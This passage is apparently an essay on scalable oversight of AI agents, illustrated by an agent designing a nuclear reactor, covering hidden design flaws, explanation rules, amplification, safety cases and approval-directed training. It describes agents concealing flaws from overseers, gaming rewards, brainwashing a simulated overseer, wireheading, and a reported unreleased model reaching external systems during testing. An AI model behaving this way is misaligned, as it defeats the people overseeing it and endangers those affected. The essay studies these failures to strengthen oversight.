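The risk also depends heavily on how well the flaw is hidden. If the director notices something odd about the ten flawed designs and lowers their scores by one standard deviation, the chance of a flawed winner among 1,000 candidates falls from 66% to 15%. If she deducts the whole advantage, it falls to 1%. If the flaw raises scores by three standard deviations and she notices nothing, the chance is 97%.

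She could also select less strictly, by picking a design at random from the best hundred. It would be flawed only 7 or 8% of the time. But its score would average about 1.8, while a typical winner scores 3.6, so she would lose about half of what the search had gained.

The exact percentages depend on the bell curves, and the effect occurs only if the flaw raises the score. A flaw that reduced the reactor's output would make a design less likely to win. But it is easy to think of flaws that would raise the score, such as a missing temperature sensor, because many safety features cost money and nobody notices their absence until something goes wrong.

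Training can do the same thing when it selects among behaviors. A commenter on another of Christiano's posts described an agent whose line of thought has nothing to do with fooling its overseer but happens to lead her to misjudge it. That line of thought earns a high reward, so training reinforces it. Someone who searched the agent's reasoning for a plan to deceive the overseer would find none.

### The fusion generator

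In the selection example, the director gives the design the wrong score. *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes a design that does exactly what its user asked for. The user asks a future language model, "GPT-N", for a cheap, simple fusion generator that he could build in his garage. He builds it, finds that it works and puts the plans online, and soon people everywhere have cheap, clean power.

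He never thinks to ask GPT-N whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. GPT-N would answer yes, but its output doesn't mention the risk unless he asks. Other people eventually work it out, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead in a garage, because the plans have been copied all over the world and can't be withdrawn.

Wentworth concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety relies on a human asking the right questions. A powerful AI is most valuable on problems too complicated for people, where people are also least likely to know what could go wrong. He compares the user to a two-year-old playing on top of a table saw. Manufacturers can build a saw that stops when it touches skin. He wants AI developers to do something similar by giving the AI its own model of what people want and having it fit its solutions to that model.

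Developers would still have to ask some of the right questions themselves, but only once, while users have to ask them every time. If users overlook a serious danger in 1% of uses, independently each time, the chance of at least one such mistake in 300 uses is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

One commenter doubted that the risk per use would stay constant, since accident rates have fallen over the last few centuries as people learned from accidents and became more careful. If the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance of ever having an accident stays below 2%. The objection is fair for most technologies, but not for one whose first accident is irreversible, such as the publication of Wentworth's plans.

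Byrnes asked whether the story needed an AI at all, since an inventor could spend years designing the same generator without help and publish it without ever thinking of bombs. Wentworth more or less agreed. Byrnes said ordinary measures could then reduce the problem, such as compulsory courses that teach inventors to think of unintended consequences, structured interviews, and red teams (groups that look for ways to break or misuse a design). He didn't expect people to solve the problem completely, but he didn't expect any AI to either, because no AI will be omniscient.

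Wentworth answered that a system's ability to notice subtle problems should grow along with its ability to design complex machines. An AI that can design machines far beyond human understanding needs an equally superhuman ability to judge whether they will do what people intend.

Byrnes's measures would probably have worked in the fusion story, because a red team would surely ask whether a fusion device could be made into a bomb. They would also help the director, because outsiders who have never seen a rod pattern can ask who might steal the fuel, or what happens to the reactor if the firm goes bankrupt. But a red team can raise only the dangers its members can imagine. Wentworth has the better argument about the rod pattern itself, where the danger may be an effect no physicist has had reason to consider.

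Another commenter proposed a system that would help only once it was confident that the user understood the implications of his request. It would keep talking to the inventor until he understood and approved of what his generator would do to society. The system would have to raise the subject itself, so this can work only if the system has thought of the bomb.

### Hiring experts

A reactor physicist hired by the director could judge most of the plan. The pumps, pipes and pressure vessel are variations on equipment that specialists have studied for decades, and a specialist would immediately recognise xenon poisoning or a positive void coefficient.

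The agent's search also favours flawed designs that the expert misses, and a larger search finds more of them. Suppose she recognises and rejects nine of the ten flawed designs among the 1,000. The one she misses will rank first about one time in eight. This is much better than two times in three, but it is a high failure rate for an expert who catches 90% of the flaws. If the agent searches 100,000 designs and she still catches 90% of the flawed ones, she misses 100, and one of them ranks first almost 60% of the time.

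A second physicist would help to the extent that her mistakes differ from the first one's. If both learned from the same textbooks and use the same software, they may make the same mistakes. If they disagreed, the director could compare their careers and ask each to respond to the other, but she would still be choosing between two arguments about reactor physics that she can't assess.

With an expert's help, the score B(y) comes from someone who knows much more, but Arbital's condition depends on how that person's knowledge compares with the agent's. The expert probably knows everything relevant that the agent knows about a standard pump, but she may not know everything relevant that it has learned about a rod pattern from millions of simulations.

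### Asking more questions

Questions help most when the director knows what to ask. If she asks what powers the cooling pumps, she will learn that the agent assumed the grid never fails. She can also ask broad questions that require no knowledge of reactors.

In the discussion under Wentworth's *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), a researcher who posts as Buck defended asking an AI broad questions. He suggested asking whether it is unaligned (has aims other than the ones people intended), whether it will end up disempowering people, and whether they will be happy with the outcome of the action it has just proposed, repeating the questions every five minutes if necessary. He thought that in many cases an unaligned AI could easily answer these questions correctly well before it was powerful enough to kill everyone, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate.

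Wentworth gave three reasons for doubt. First, he expects that nobody will ask, mainly because he considers any organisation of more than ten people dysfunctional by default. Two others in the discussion thought this unlikely, and the director at least has good reason to ask. Second, he objected that nobody knows how to train an AI to take the literal meaning of a question, look up the answer in its own model of the world and translate that answer back into words. An AI trained to predict text will produce the text that usually follows such a question. This isn't lying, but people deceive themselves if they treat that text as the AI's considered opinion.

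Wentworth said that even with an AI that answers honestly, people wouldn't know which questions matter. Asking whether they will be happy with the outcome leaves out harm they never notice. The director could be happy with a reactor that slowly leaks into the groundwater. She could ask the agent what else to ask, but to check its answer she would already need to know what was important.

A commenter named William_S found it odd that an AI could design a working fusion generator but be unable to say whether people would be happy with it. Ramana Kumar replied that developers can train an AI to design the generator because they can use sensors, simulations and test runs to measure whether it works. They have no comparable way to measure whether people will be happy with all its consequences. The director's agent could therefore be excellent at raising heat output and poor at answering her broadest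 question, even though the same training produced both abilities.

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a way to discourage an agent from forbidden actions even when the overseer's questions seldom reveal them. The overseer sets a penalty large enough to make up for the low chance of detection. If hiding a flaw earns the agent 2 extra points, and a randomly chosen hint exposes the flaw once in 1,000 attempts, a penalty of more than 2,000 points makes the expected penalty for hiding it larger than the gain.

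The proposal assumes that the overseer can describe a set of hints that always includes at least one that could expose the concealment, and that the agent correctly understands the new reward. The director could probably describe such a set for missing pumps and false invoices, but not for physics she has never heard of. No penalty would make the agent reveal a flaw it doesn't know about.

### Whether checking is easier than designing

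People often hope an overseer can manage with less knowledge than the agent, since checking an answer takes less skill than finding it. A Sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Much of the reactor plan is also easier to check than to produce. The director can compare the total cost with the budget, and a junior engineer can confirm that the vessel fits through the gate.

Arbital's partial Sudoku seems to be a counterexample, but according to a comment on the page, the agent can justify its answer by revealing the rest of its solution, and it is easy to give the agent a reason to do so. The comment contrasts this with another of Arbital's examples, in which the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. An agent can prove that a picture contains a message by showing how to decode it, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. If the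 overseer can't tell the pictures apart, she has to give them all the same score, so she either rewards pictures with hidden messages or fails to reward clean ones.

A test can confirm that a reactor produces 50 megawatts. It is harder to confirm that nothing will make the reactor melt, because a single bad sequence of events would refute the claim and someone has to rule out every one. If a plant has 60 components that can each be working or broken, there are 2⁶⁰ possible combinations, or about a billion billion. A simulator that tested a million combinations every second would need more than 36,000 years to test them all, even without varying the order of the failures. Engineers avoid this search by showing that whole classes of combinations can't cause harm, which requires them to understand the plant.

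Participants in another forum discussion disagreed about whether people could check an AI that was building a fusion plant. One wanted to divide the project into short tasks that people could have done themselves, with people and other AI systems checking each result. To keep the checkers alert, another AI would occasionally insert an obviously sabotaged result, much as airport screeners sometimes see a digitally inserted gun.

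His opponent replied that a person doing a job needs to find only one sane plan, but a person checking an AI has to rule out every insane one. He imagined a maintenance procedure that opens a vacuum chamber so that a loose nut shoots out of the window like a bullet. A human checker would read only "open vacuum valve 6" and could not easily deduce what the nut would do.

Dividing up the work suits a project like a reactor better than this example suggests, because engineers already inspect such projects part by part. It works less well for dangers that come from how the parts interact, such as the cooling pumps' dependence on the winter grid.

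The design also affects how hard a plan is to check. If a core's rods are in a regular grid, a reviewer can reuse decades of measurements and calculate one section to learn about many others. With an irregular pattern, she may have to analyze every position separately. The director could tell the agent to consider only designs that her experts know how to check, and pay for the extra fuel. If she wants the heat expected from the irregular pattern, someone has to give her experts a reason to believe the pattern is safe, and only the agent has studied it.

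## Requiring an explanation before the agent acts, and what the rule costs

The director can try to get that reason by refusing to sign until the agent explains the rod pattern. The commenter who questioned Christiano in 2019 suggested three versions of this rule.

In the simplest approach, the overseer gives a low rating to any action whose rationale she can't follow. The director rejects the irregular pattern, and if her ratings are also the agent's rewards in training, the agent learns to propose ordinary cores. The commenter accepted that this would limit the agent to the overseer's level, but expected amplification to raise that level later.

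Alternatively, the agent submits an explanation with the action, and the overseer uses it as a hint when she judges the action. The director might never work out alone why uneven spacing helps, but she might be able to follow the reasoning if the agent gave it to her.

In the third version, the overseer judges the action as if it had been her own idea. This standard is easier to meet, because people often act on their own ideas when they only partly understand them.

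Giving baffling plans low ratings is useful in training. A guest on AXRP (2025), an interview podcast about AI safety, discussed agents that scheme to get reward without doing what people wanted. If the overseer rates each action before the agent takes it and doesn't understand how the scheme works, she has no reason to rate the scheme's early steps highly, so by default training doesn't encourage them.

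The commenter used "understand" in a fairly weak sense. The overseer only had to see that the action was good, even if she couldn't say why. The agent could explain an action by saying that it had worked before and that she could check this. Much of the disagreement with Christiano was about whether to allow explanations like that.

### One decision about the rod pattern

Suppose the firm requires a submitted explanation, and the agent asks the director to approve the core and order the reactor vessel.

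The agent first states exactly what it will do and what nobody could undo. Ordering the vessel commits the firm to spending £30 million and to a particular core width, but it can't hurt anyone. Loading the fuel and raising the power could hurt people, so the director removes those steps from the proposal and requires a separate signature for each.

The agent then explains the core under five headings:

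- How it works. In a regular grid of identical rods, the rods near the middle receive the most neutrons and run hottest, which limits the power of the whole core. The irregular spacing evens out the neutrons, so more of the rods can run close to their limit.
- What the instruments should show. At very low power, the hottest rod should produce 1.2 times as much heat as the average rod, compared with 1.5 times in a regular grid. With water flowing past them, the rods should vibrate 20 to 30 times a second.
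- How it could fail. Less water flows through the narrowest gaps, so the rods beside them could overheat. Vibration could wear through the metal around the fuel. If both cooling pumps stop, the operators have 40 minutes to restart one.
- What the agent rejected. A regular grid with richer fuel near the edge gives two thirds of the improvement, and engineers already use this method in existing reactors.
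- What the agent doesn't know. Nobody has measured vibration in gaps this uneven, and the simulator assumes that the metal swells evenly over ten years.

The agent has to explain how the core works because very different machines can produce the same output. A reply in *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach* gives the example of an AI that builds a machine to put out electricity and helium, as a fusion reactor does. The AI could instead supply a battery and a leaking balloon. Specifying those two outputs also does nothing to limit others, such as radiation.

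The director can check the agent's predicted measurements without knowing physics. She can see whether an instrument reads 1.2 even though she can't assess the theory of neutrons. The agent has to predict the measurements before anyone takes them, because it could probably explain almost any result afterwards.

She sends the section on vibration to a specialist and asks about the pumps herself. The agent's 40 minutes is the time before the core overheats, and the agent had assumed the grid would be back by then. The director remembers a nine-hour power cut last winter. The agent adds two diesel generators to the plan, and she asks whether they would be in the same basement.

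She could refuse the irregular pattern and take the regular grid with richer fuel. That would give up a third of the improvement, but her experts know how to check such a core. Or she could ask for a smaller trial that the firm can reverse. Engineers would build a full-size bundle of rods with electric heaters in place of uranium, pump hot water through it, and switch it off if the rods rattled. The trial would cost £2 million and take eight months.

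If the rods vibrate 24 times a second, the specialist has some reason to trust the agent's predictions about wear. If they vibrate 55 times a second, the agent has misunderstood how they move, and the director should withhold her signature even though nothing has broken and the rods might still last for decades.

The trial with heaters can't test how neutrons behave, so that needs a separate experiment in a laboratory's low-power test reactor. Neither trial can show ten years of swelling, so the director might approve the vessel after both but make later approvals depend on taking rods out for inspection every two years. If she is never satisfied, the firm doesn't build the core, because the agent has the burden of showing that the plan is safe.

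### What the rule does for different kinds of ignorance

Suppose the agent knows that the core overheats when two pumps fail together. If it left this out of earlier reports only because it wasn't rewarded for mentioning awkward facts, it will probably report the problem once a section on failures is compulsory. If it wants to hide the problem, it now has to leave the pumps out of that section or make a false statement about them that an expert can at least test. But the agent can also search for explanations that the director will accept, using the same ability it uses to find good designs.

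If the rod pattern came from a blind search, an honest agent must admit that it knows only the pattern's score, and the rule blocks the plan. The rule protects people from unforeseen physics better than honesty alone, but it also blocks patterns that would have been safe.

The agent could respond by moving one rod at a time in the simulator and find, say, that most of the improvement comes from twelve rods near the edge. It might then propose a regular grid with only those twelve moved, which is much easier to explain. It could instead make up a plausible reason for the original pattern. The two documents might look much the same to the director, so she would have to rely on whether their predictions came true.

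When the agent and the director each know half of what matters, the rule works as it did with the pumps, but only if the agent writes down the right assumption and the right person reads it. The director could easily miss the assumption about the winter grid in a list of 3,000, so the director should ask the agent to list first the assumptions that would do the most harm if wrong. If several agents share the job, each can fully explain its own part while nobody explains how the parts fit together.

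### Actions that work for undiscovered reasons

Christiano's main objection to giving unexplained actions low ratings was that some actions reliably have good results even though it is very hard to discover why. He thought it plausible that people rely heavily on such regularities whenever they behave intelligently. An overseer who insists on an explanation cannot use these regularities.

Suppose the agent studies the records of hundreds of plants and finds that starting the cooling pumps in a certain sequence is followed by fewer leaks. No engineer can explain why. The director refuses to use the sequence, while another firm adopts it and saves money on repairs.

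The loss goes beyond individual actions. Christiano pointed out that if a system trained on past data could predict good consequences that the overseer couldn't, the agent would have no motive to use that knowledge on her behalf. She would be rewarding it for acting as if it lacked the knowledge. Wentworth remarked in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* that it is easy to design an AI that is probably safe but can't do anything very impressive.

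Asking for an explanation recovers some of this lost knowledge, but Christiano saw two problems. An overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, and the agent proposing the action may not give one. An agent can also learn things from complicated regularities in its training data, and a hint isn't enough to convey them. After millions of simulations, the director's agent may be good at predicting which gaps will make a rod rattle without having a rule it could write down.

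How serious the rule's drawbacks are depends on what AI systems other people build. In the same discussion, someone suggested that an AI with a decent person's level of moral reasoning might be good enough. Another person replied that they thought moral reasoning was less difficult than judging whether people really understand and control their situation, but agreed that human-level reasoning would be fine if nobody else was building AI systems that reasoned more powerfully.

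*A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* makes a similar point about safe methods that are much less competitive than unsafe ones. They could still be useful if campaigners managed to stop people from building or deploying the more competitive but unsafe systems, though that would be hard too. Governments have largely done this for reactors. The firm across the river also needs a licence, so the director gives it little advantage by insisting on an explanation that the regulator would want anyway. She could still lose to a firm in a country with a laxer regulator.

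### Letting past results count

The commenter asked why an overseer couldn't simply rate an action highly after seeing that it had turned out well. Christiano answered that if people accept the argument "well it worked, didn't it?", the agent may again know something they don't, in particular why the action was bad even though it looked good. Starting the pumps in the new order might prevent leaks or cause a surge that resets the leak detector, and the repair records could look the same either way.

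The commenter reasonably replied that people run this risk even without AI. Someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks might try various defences until one happens to stop the alerts, then use it everywhere. The commenter found this hard to reconcile with Christiano's claim that people understand why their own sophisticated decisions work.

The commenter has a point, but the number of attempts matters a lot. Suppose one procedure in 10,000 silences the leak detector without stopping any leaks. An engineer who tries a dozen procedures has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. An agent that tries a million will find about a hundred, and they will have some of the best records of all the procedures it tried.

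A comment in a later discussion of Christiano's programme suggests a compromise and illustrates it with the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who wrote down many theorems without proofs. If other people keep proving his hunches right, they may reasonably trust the next one before anyone can prove it, because the idea that his method produces true statements is simpler than the idea that it does so only when somebody can check. This reasoning fails if the source of the statements is telling the truth to earn trust that it means to exploit later. Such a source cares whether people can check a statement, so they would have to know what was going on inside it before trusting the statements they can't check.

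The director could apply this to the pumps. If inspectors who don't rely on the detector open the pipes at fifty plants and find fewer leaks, she has good evidence that the new order prevents leaks, but no evidence yet that the pumps will last as long. If the agent had any influence over which plants the inspectors visited, she should start again.

### Consequences that nobody has traced

Christiano also doubted that "only accept actions that we understand" had a clear meaning, since nobody can trace all the consequences of any action. He asked how an overseer could penalise an action that was unacceptable for reasons she didn't know.

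A correct explanation can still miss a serious harm, as happened with refrigerants. In 1930 the American engineer Thomas Midgley demonstrated one of the first chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) refrigerants by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. Unlike several refrigerants then in use, the gas was neither poisonous nor flammable, and Midgley could explain that this was because its molecules hardly react with anything. But their low reactivity also lets them survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and the chlorine destroys ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974. An overseer who applied the explanation rule in 1930 would have heard a correct explanation, watched a successful test and approved the gas.

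The commenter responded to this difficulty by suggesting that the overseer treat the action as her own idea. She would then need only as much understanding as she would expect of herself. That works fairly well for the pipes and the building, where the agent's ideas resemble ones she might have had. But she can't easily imagine having thought of the rod pattern, because nobody could have thought of it without the agent's search.

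Another way to make the rule definite is to list the harms that matter and require the agent to explain why each won't happen. For the reactor, the director might list a release of radioactive material, theft of the fuel, injuries during construction and bankruptcy. She approves once she accepts the explanation for every item. She knows exactly what she has agreed to, but she has no protection against harms missing from the list, and nobody in 1930 would have listed damage to the ozone layer.

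### Strengthening the overseer

If the plan is too hard for the director to judge alone, amplification might help her. She could give the explanation to 200 AI assistants and ask one to calculate the water flow through the narrowest gap, another to compare the vibration figures with published experiments, and a third to look for assumptions about the site. Each assistant can pass parts of its question to others. The director then judges the plan from their combined answers.

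Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, doubted that the director's good intentions would survive this arrangement. He compared it to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside couldn't use that understanding to say which restaurants he likes. Similarly, the 200 assistants and the director might together understand the rod pattern while she understood none of it. Christiano replied that misalignment comes from specific kinds of optimisation. He said he wasn't claiming that a system is aligned whenever its parts are.

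Even if amplification works, the overseer might always lag behind the agent, as Christiano feared. A simple model shows what this might cost. Suppose the difficulty of the plans that agents can find doubles every six months, and the amplified overseer can always follow plans up to a fraction k of that difficulty. A plan at the limit of the agent's ability then has to wait

6 × log₂(1/k) months

before she can follow it. If k is 0.7, this is about three months. If k is 0.1, it is about 20 months.

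In this model the overseer never catches up with the newest plans, but every plan is eventually explained, and the firm stays a fixed time behind its less careful rivals. A three-month delay would hardly matter for a reactor that takes years to build, but it could be decisive in defending a computer network. Christiano's worry is more serious if k shrinks as plans get harder, because the delay then keeps growing. Nobody knows whether k is more likely to shrink or stay constant.

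In a related discussion, one researcher was hopeful because he expected training to improve systems slowly and continuously, so that an earlier version, once amplified, could always oversee the current one. Another participant pointed out that people sometimes see where a line of thought is going and jump to the end, and that future training methods might produce similar jumps. The overseer would then suddenly be far behind the system it had to oversee.

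A strengthened overseer also costs more to run. In reply to a question about this, Christiano said that an overseer ten times as expensive as the agent should judge fewer than a tenth as many actions as the agent takes. If the overseer judges a fraction f of the agent's actions, the total cost is 1 + 10f times the cost of the agent alone. Judging every action makes the system eleven times as expensive, while judging one in a hundred adds 10%. Judging a sample may be enough during training, but when the agent is working on a real reactor, the explanation rule covers every consequential action, so the cost depends on the fraction of its actions that are consequential.

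### Technologies that people used before they could explain them

General anaesthesia is probably the best argument against a strict explanation rule. In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston so that a surgeon could remove a tumour from the man's neck. Surgeons in Europe were using ether within months. Researchers have found many of the proteins in nerve cells that anaesthetics act on, but they still don't fully agree on how the drugs produce unconsciousness. If doctors had waited for an explanation, surgeons would have operated on conscious patients for well over a century.

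Ether suited trial and error unusually well. The doctor treated one patient at a time, saw the effect within minutes and could take the mask away. Surgery without ether was also dreadful enough to justify a good deal of risk.

Even so, some patients died because doctors didn't understand what they were giving. In January 1848 Hannah Greener, a 15-year-old English girl, died within minutes of inhaling chloroform for the removal of a toenail. Doctors argued for decades about whether breathing or the heart failed first in such deaths. In 1911 the physician Goodman Levy showed in cats that chloroform could cause a fatal heart rhythm, and that this happened under light doses, which many doctors had considered safer.

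Trial and error worked much less well for the sedative thalidomide. A West German company began selling it in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It did the women little obvious harm but caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. Nobody could see the defects until months after the mothers had taken the drug, and the company didn't withdraw it until 1961. Scientists didn't identify the main protein involved until 2010.

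The director's reactor resembles thalidomide more than ether. Its worst effects are irreversible, could take years to appear, and would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. The firm also has a decent alternative in the regular grid, so it would lose much less by waiting than surgical patients would have lost in 1846.

### Asking for more when more is at stake

These cases suggest a graded rule, in which the agent has to explain more as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to reverse. The director might divide up her agent's work like this:

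| Action | What could go wrong | What the agent must provide first |
|---|---|---|
| Repaint the turbine hall | The firm pays for it twice | A price |
| Order the reactor vessel | The firm loses £30 million | An explanation of the core that her experts accept, and results from both trials |
| Load the fuel and start the reaction at very low power | The fuel becomes radioactive, or the reaction grows too fast | A prediction for every instrument, and a reason why the reaction will stay under control if the predictions are wrong |
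| Run at full power | Radioactive material escapes | Low-power measurements that match the predictions, an answer to every known way of failing, and a licence |

A rough calculation shows where to set the levels. Let p be the chance that an action has a serious hidden flaw, L the loss if it does, c the chance that an explanation would expose the flaw, and K the cost of getting the explanation, including the delay. The explanation is worth requiring if

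p × c × L > K.

For the rod pattern, suppose that experts and trials cost £3 million and a year's delay loses £2 million of extra heat, so K is £5 million. If an accident would cost £5 billion and an explanation would expose half of all flaws, the explanation is worth requiring whenever p is above 0.2%. For the paint, suppose that an explanation costs £2,000 and a mistake £10,000. If the explanation would again expose half of all flaws, it is worth requiring only if p is above 40%.

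The director can't measure p, but she only has to decide whether it is above one in 500. A design that ranked first in a long search could easily be that dangerous.

Deciding which level an action belongs to may itself require understanding. The planners of the 1986 Chernobyl experiment thought of it as a test of electrical equipment, so they didn't coordinate it properly with the people responsible for the reactor's safety. An agent could also divide a dangerous step into many small ones, each harmless enough to need no explanation. For example, it could order 400 valves one at a time, though together they may determine how the plant cools itself. The director therefore has to ask what each action is part of, and put anything unfamiliar at a high level until someone has shown that it belongs lower down.

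### Safety cases

AI companies already apply a kind of graded rule to their own systems. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. In such a policy, a company typically names dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards if a model acquires them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of these policies. Companies typically test their models during training and both before and after deployment.

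A safety case is closer to the explanation rule. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where accidents can kill people have used them for decades. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain required offshore platform operators to submit safety cases to a regulator. The operator has to argue that the platform is safe, much as the explanation rule requires the agent to argue for its core.

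A safety case starts with a specific claim, such as "this reactor will not release dangerous amounts of radioactive material while it runs at up to 50 megawatts on this site". The author divides it into smaller claims, for example that the operators can always stop the reaction, that the core will stay cool afterwards, and that the building will contain whatever escapes from the fuel. The author then lists the evidence and assumptions that support each smaller claim. A reviewer can check the evidence that the core will stay cool and see, for example, what it assumes about the power grid.

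The director would need a second safety case, for the agent itself, because the agent will also be hiring contractors and managing construction. That case might argue that the agent isn't capable of causing a disaster, that other safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that people can trust it not to try. The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops being valid when the developers improve the agent. The third is much harder to support, because an untrustworthy agent might behave well during testing.

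Most discussion of AI safety cases concerns the moment of deployment, including the definition by Feakins and colleagues. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, likewise applies its risk assessments to models the company has deployed externally. It extends them to internal use in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

However, a model can do harm before its release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. In August 2026 the company said it was tightening its controls, and it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards. A safety case written for the model's release would have come too late to prevent the incident.

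Requiring the safety case before training would solve the timing problem, but the case would be harder to write because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The company would have to rely mainly on its containment measures, such as which networks the model can reach, who watches it and how quickly they can stop it. It could also predict the model's abilities at several points in the training run and promise to halt if the model exceeded those predictions. Nuclear operators do something similar when they raise a new reactor's power in steps.

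The value of a safety case also depends on who judges it. In the policies that METR compared, companies say they intend to explore oversight by boards or third parties, which leaves them a lot of freedom to accept their own arguments. Outside review doesn't help much if the reviewer is careless. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was only about a year old. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the task as paperwork. The independent adviser had approved the work without reading the reports.

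## Training the agent on approval given before the outcome

The director's signature controls one plan at a time. If the firm also uses her ratings as rewards in training, they influence which plans the agent proposes. What it learns to propose depends heavily on whether good results can raise the reward for an earlier action.

### The two objectives

Let sₜ be the situation at step t, aₜ the action the agent takes there, and rₜ the reward it receives straight afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

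E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …],

where E is the expected value and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Training on approval in advance cuts off everything after rₜ. In its place, the overseer estimates how much the action improves the prospects of the whole project. Call her estimate A(sₜ, aₜ). The agent then maximises

rₜ + A(sₜ, aₜ).

She makes the estimate from what she can foresee, and nothing that happens later changes it.

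Suppose the agent decides where to put a reactor's temperature sensors and, later, how hard to run the core. The director doesn't know that one region tends to overheat. She gives 3 points to a layout with a sensor in that region and 2 to a layout without one, only because she thinks more sensors are better. After start-up, she scores the running reactor by its heat output and its readings.

| Sensor in the hot region | How the agent runs the core | Score for the layout | Score for the running | Total |
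|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Gently | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Yes | Too hot | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| No | Gently | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| No | Too hot | 2 | 10 | 12 |

With γ = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the agent to leave out the sensor and overheat the core, for 12 points. Under approval in advance, the layout earns 3 points with the sensor or 2 without it, and nothing from later steps, so the agent fits the sensor. With the sensor fitted, running gently earns 6 points and overheating only 2. The agent therefore runs the core gently and ends up with 9 points under the same scores.

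The director didn't need to know about the hot region. Her mild preference for sensors was enough because no later reward could outweigh it. If she had preferred the cheaper layout, the agent would have left the sensor out and overheated the core anyway, but training wouldn't have taught it to look for gaps in sensor coverage.

As with the explanation rule, the agent gets no reward for benefits she can't foresee, so it has no reason to propose the irregular rod pattern.

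### Christiano's version

In Christiano's *Approval directed agents*, the overseer seldom gives ratings herself. The agent predicts them instead, so one person can oversee many agents. It can predict the ratings she would give if she had assistants, powerful computers and plenty of time. She can also rate very small decisions. In chess, she might rate which line of play the agent examines next, and the choice of move would follow from that. Christiano expects many small, carefully judged decisions to add up to a system much smarter than its overseer.

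The director's rating scale affects what the agent does. Christiano imagines an agent that thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives. If she instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for an unnecessary detour and −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating for driving is 0.99 − 10, or about −9, and the agent takes the detour. Christiano also suggests giving a high rating only if the agent drives across knowing that the bridge is safe. By that standard, the director should mark down a rod pattern that the agent hadn't checked, even if it turned out to be sound.

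He argues that such agents fail gracefully. If the overseer barely looks at the proposals, the agent does half-hearted work, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal could work against her and hide it. This is somewhat reassuring about the agent's motives, but a reactor designed with little effort can still melt down.

Christiano thought the most important open question was whether anyone could build a capable agent of this kind without goal-directed behaviour appearing inside it. To predict ratings well, the agent might pursue good predictions as a goal, and then find actions that the overseer rates highly only because she misunderstands them. He proposed that she also approve the internal steps of the agent's thinking. One reader objected that this only moves her errors to those steps. Another pointed out that an agent testing every possible action on a simulated overseer would eventually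 find a description that brainwashed the simulation. The reply was that the overseer should ideally be smarter than whatever generates the options, which is the purpose of amplification.

### Judging a plan while it is still a thought

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) arrives at a similar design by starting from the problem of wireheading, in which an agent gets a high reward by taking control of whatever produces it. Byrnes presents Demski's argument as a parallel between an easy and a hard version of the problem.

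In the easy version, a formula calculates the agent's reward, say from the reactor's heat output. An agent that only tries to get a high number out of the formula can do so by editing it. The solution is for the agent to score every plan with its current formula. Editing the formula produces no heat, so that plan scores low.

In the hard version, the director takes the place of the formula, so brainwashing her is equivalent to editing the formula. The remedy works the same way, because the director, as she is now, judges the plan before the agent carries it out.

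Unlike a formula, a director can't be built into an agent, so the agent needs a learned stand-in for her, which is Byrnes's first obstacle. If she judged one plan a minute for 40 hours a week, a billion plans would take her more than 8,000 years. She may also be unable to read the plans, since they would be in whatever form the agent thinks in.

The stand-in will sometimes be wrong. If it misjudges one plan in a million, it misjudges a thousand in a billion, and any that it badly overrates will be near the top of the agent's list. If the director inspects the winning plan before signing, she may well make the same mistake, because the plan has already got past a close imitation of her.

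Byrnes's second obstacle is that even a perfect stand-in for a person would know only what that person knows. A person judging results from outside can at least see whether the lights come on, but a stand-in inside the agent's thinking has to rate ideas before anyone has tried them. Low ratings for unfamiliar ideas, such as his "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", would keep the agent from ever investigating anything new, while high ratings could let it pursue nonsense.

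### Explaining the idea to the stand-in

A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed partly solving both difficulties by rewarding the AI when the simulated human understands its explanations well enough to rerun the experiments. The commenter argued that the AI didn't start with the concept of a flux resonance, so either the concept is nonsense and the simulated human should reject it, or the AI built it from other concepts that are hopefully easier to understand.

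Xenon poisoning is a good test of this. The director had probably never heard of it, but the agent could explain it using simpler facts about neutrons and radioactive decay. She could then see why a reactor might stop by itself and which measurement would confirm the cause. The proposal should work well for ideas that can be explained this way.

Other ideas may make sense but not break down into simpler concepts, such as the agent's predictions about rattling rods, which it can't reduce to a rule. A simulated human couldn't settle the matter by rerunning the experiments either, because those experiments would also be simulated. A real director can order the trial with heated rods.

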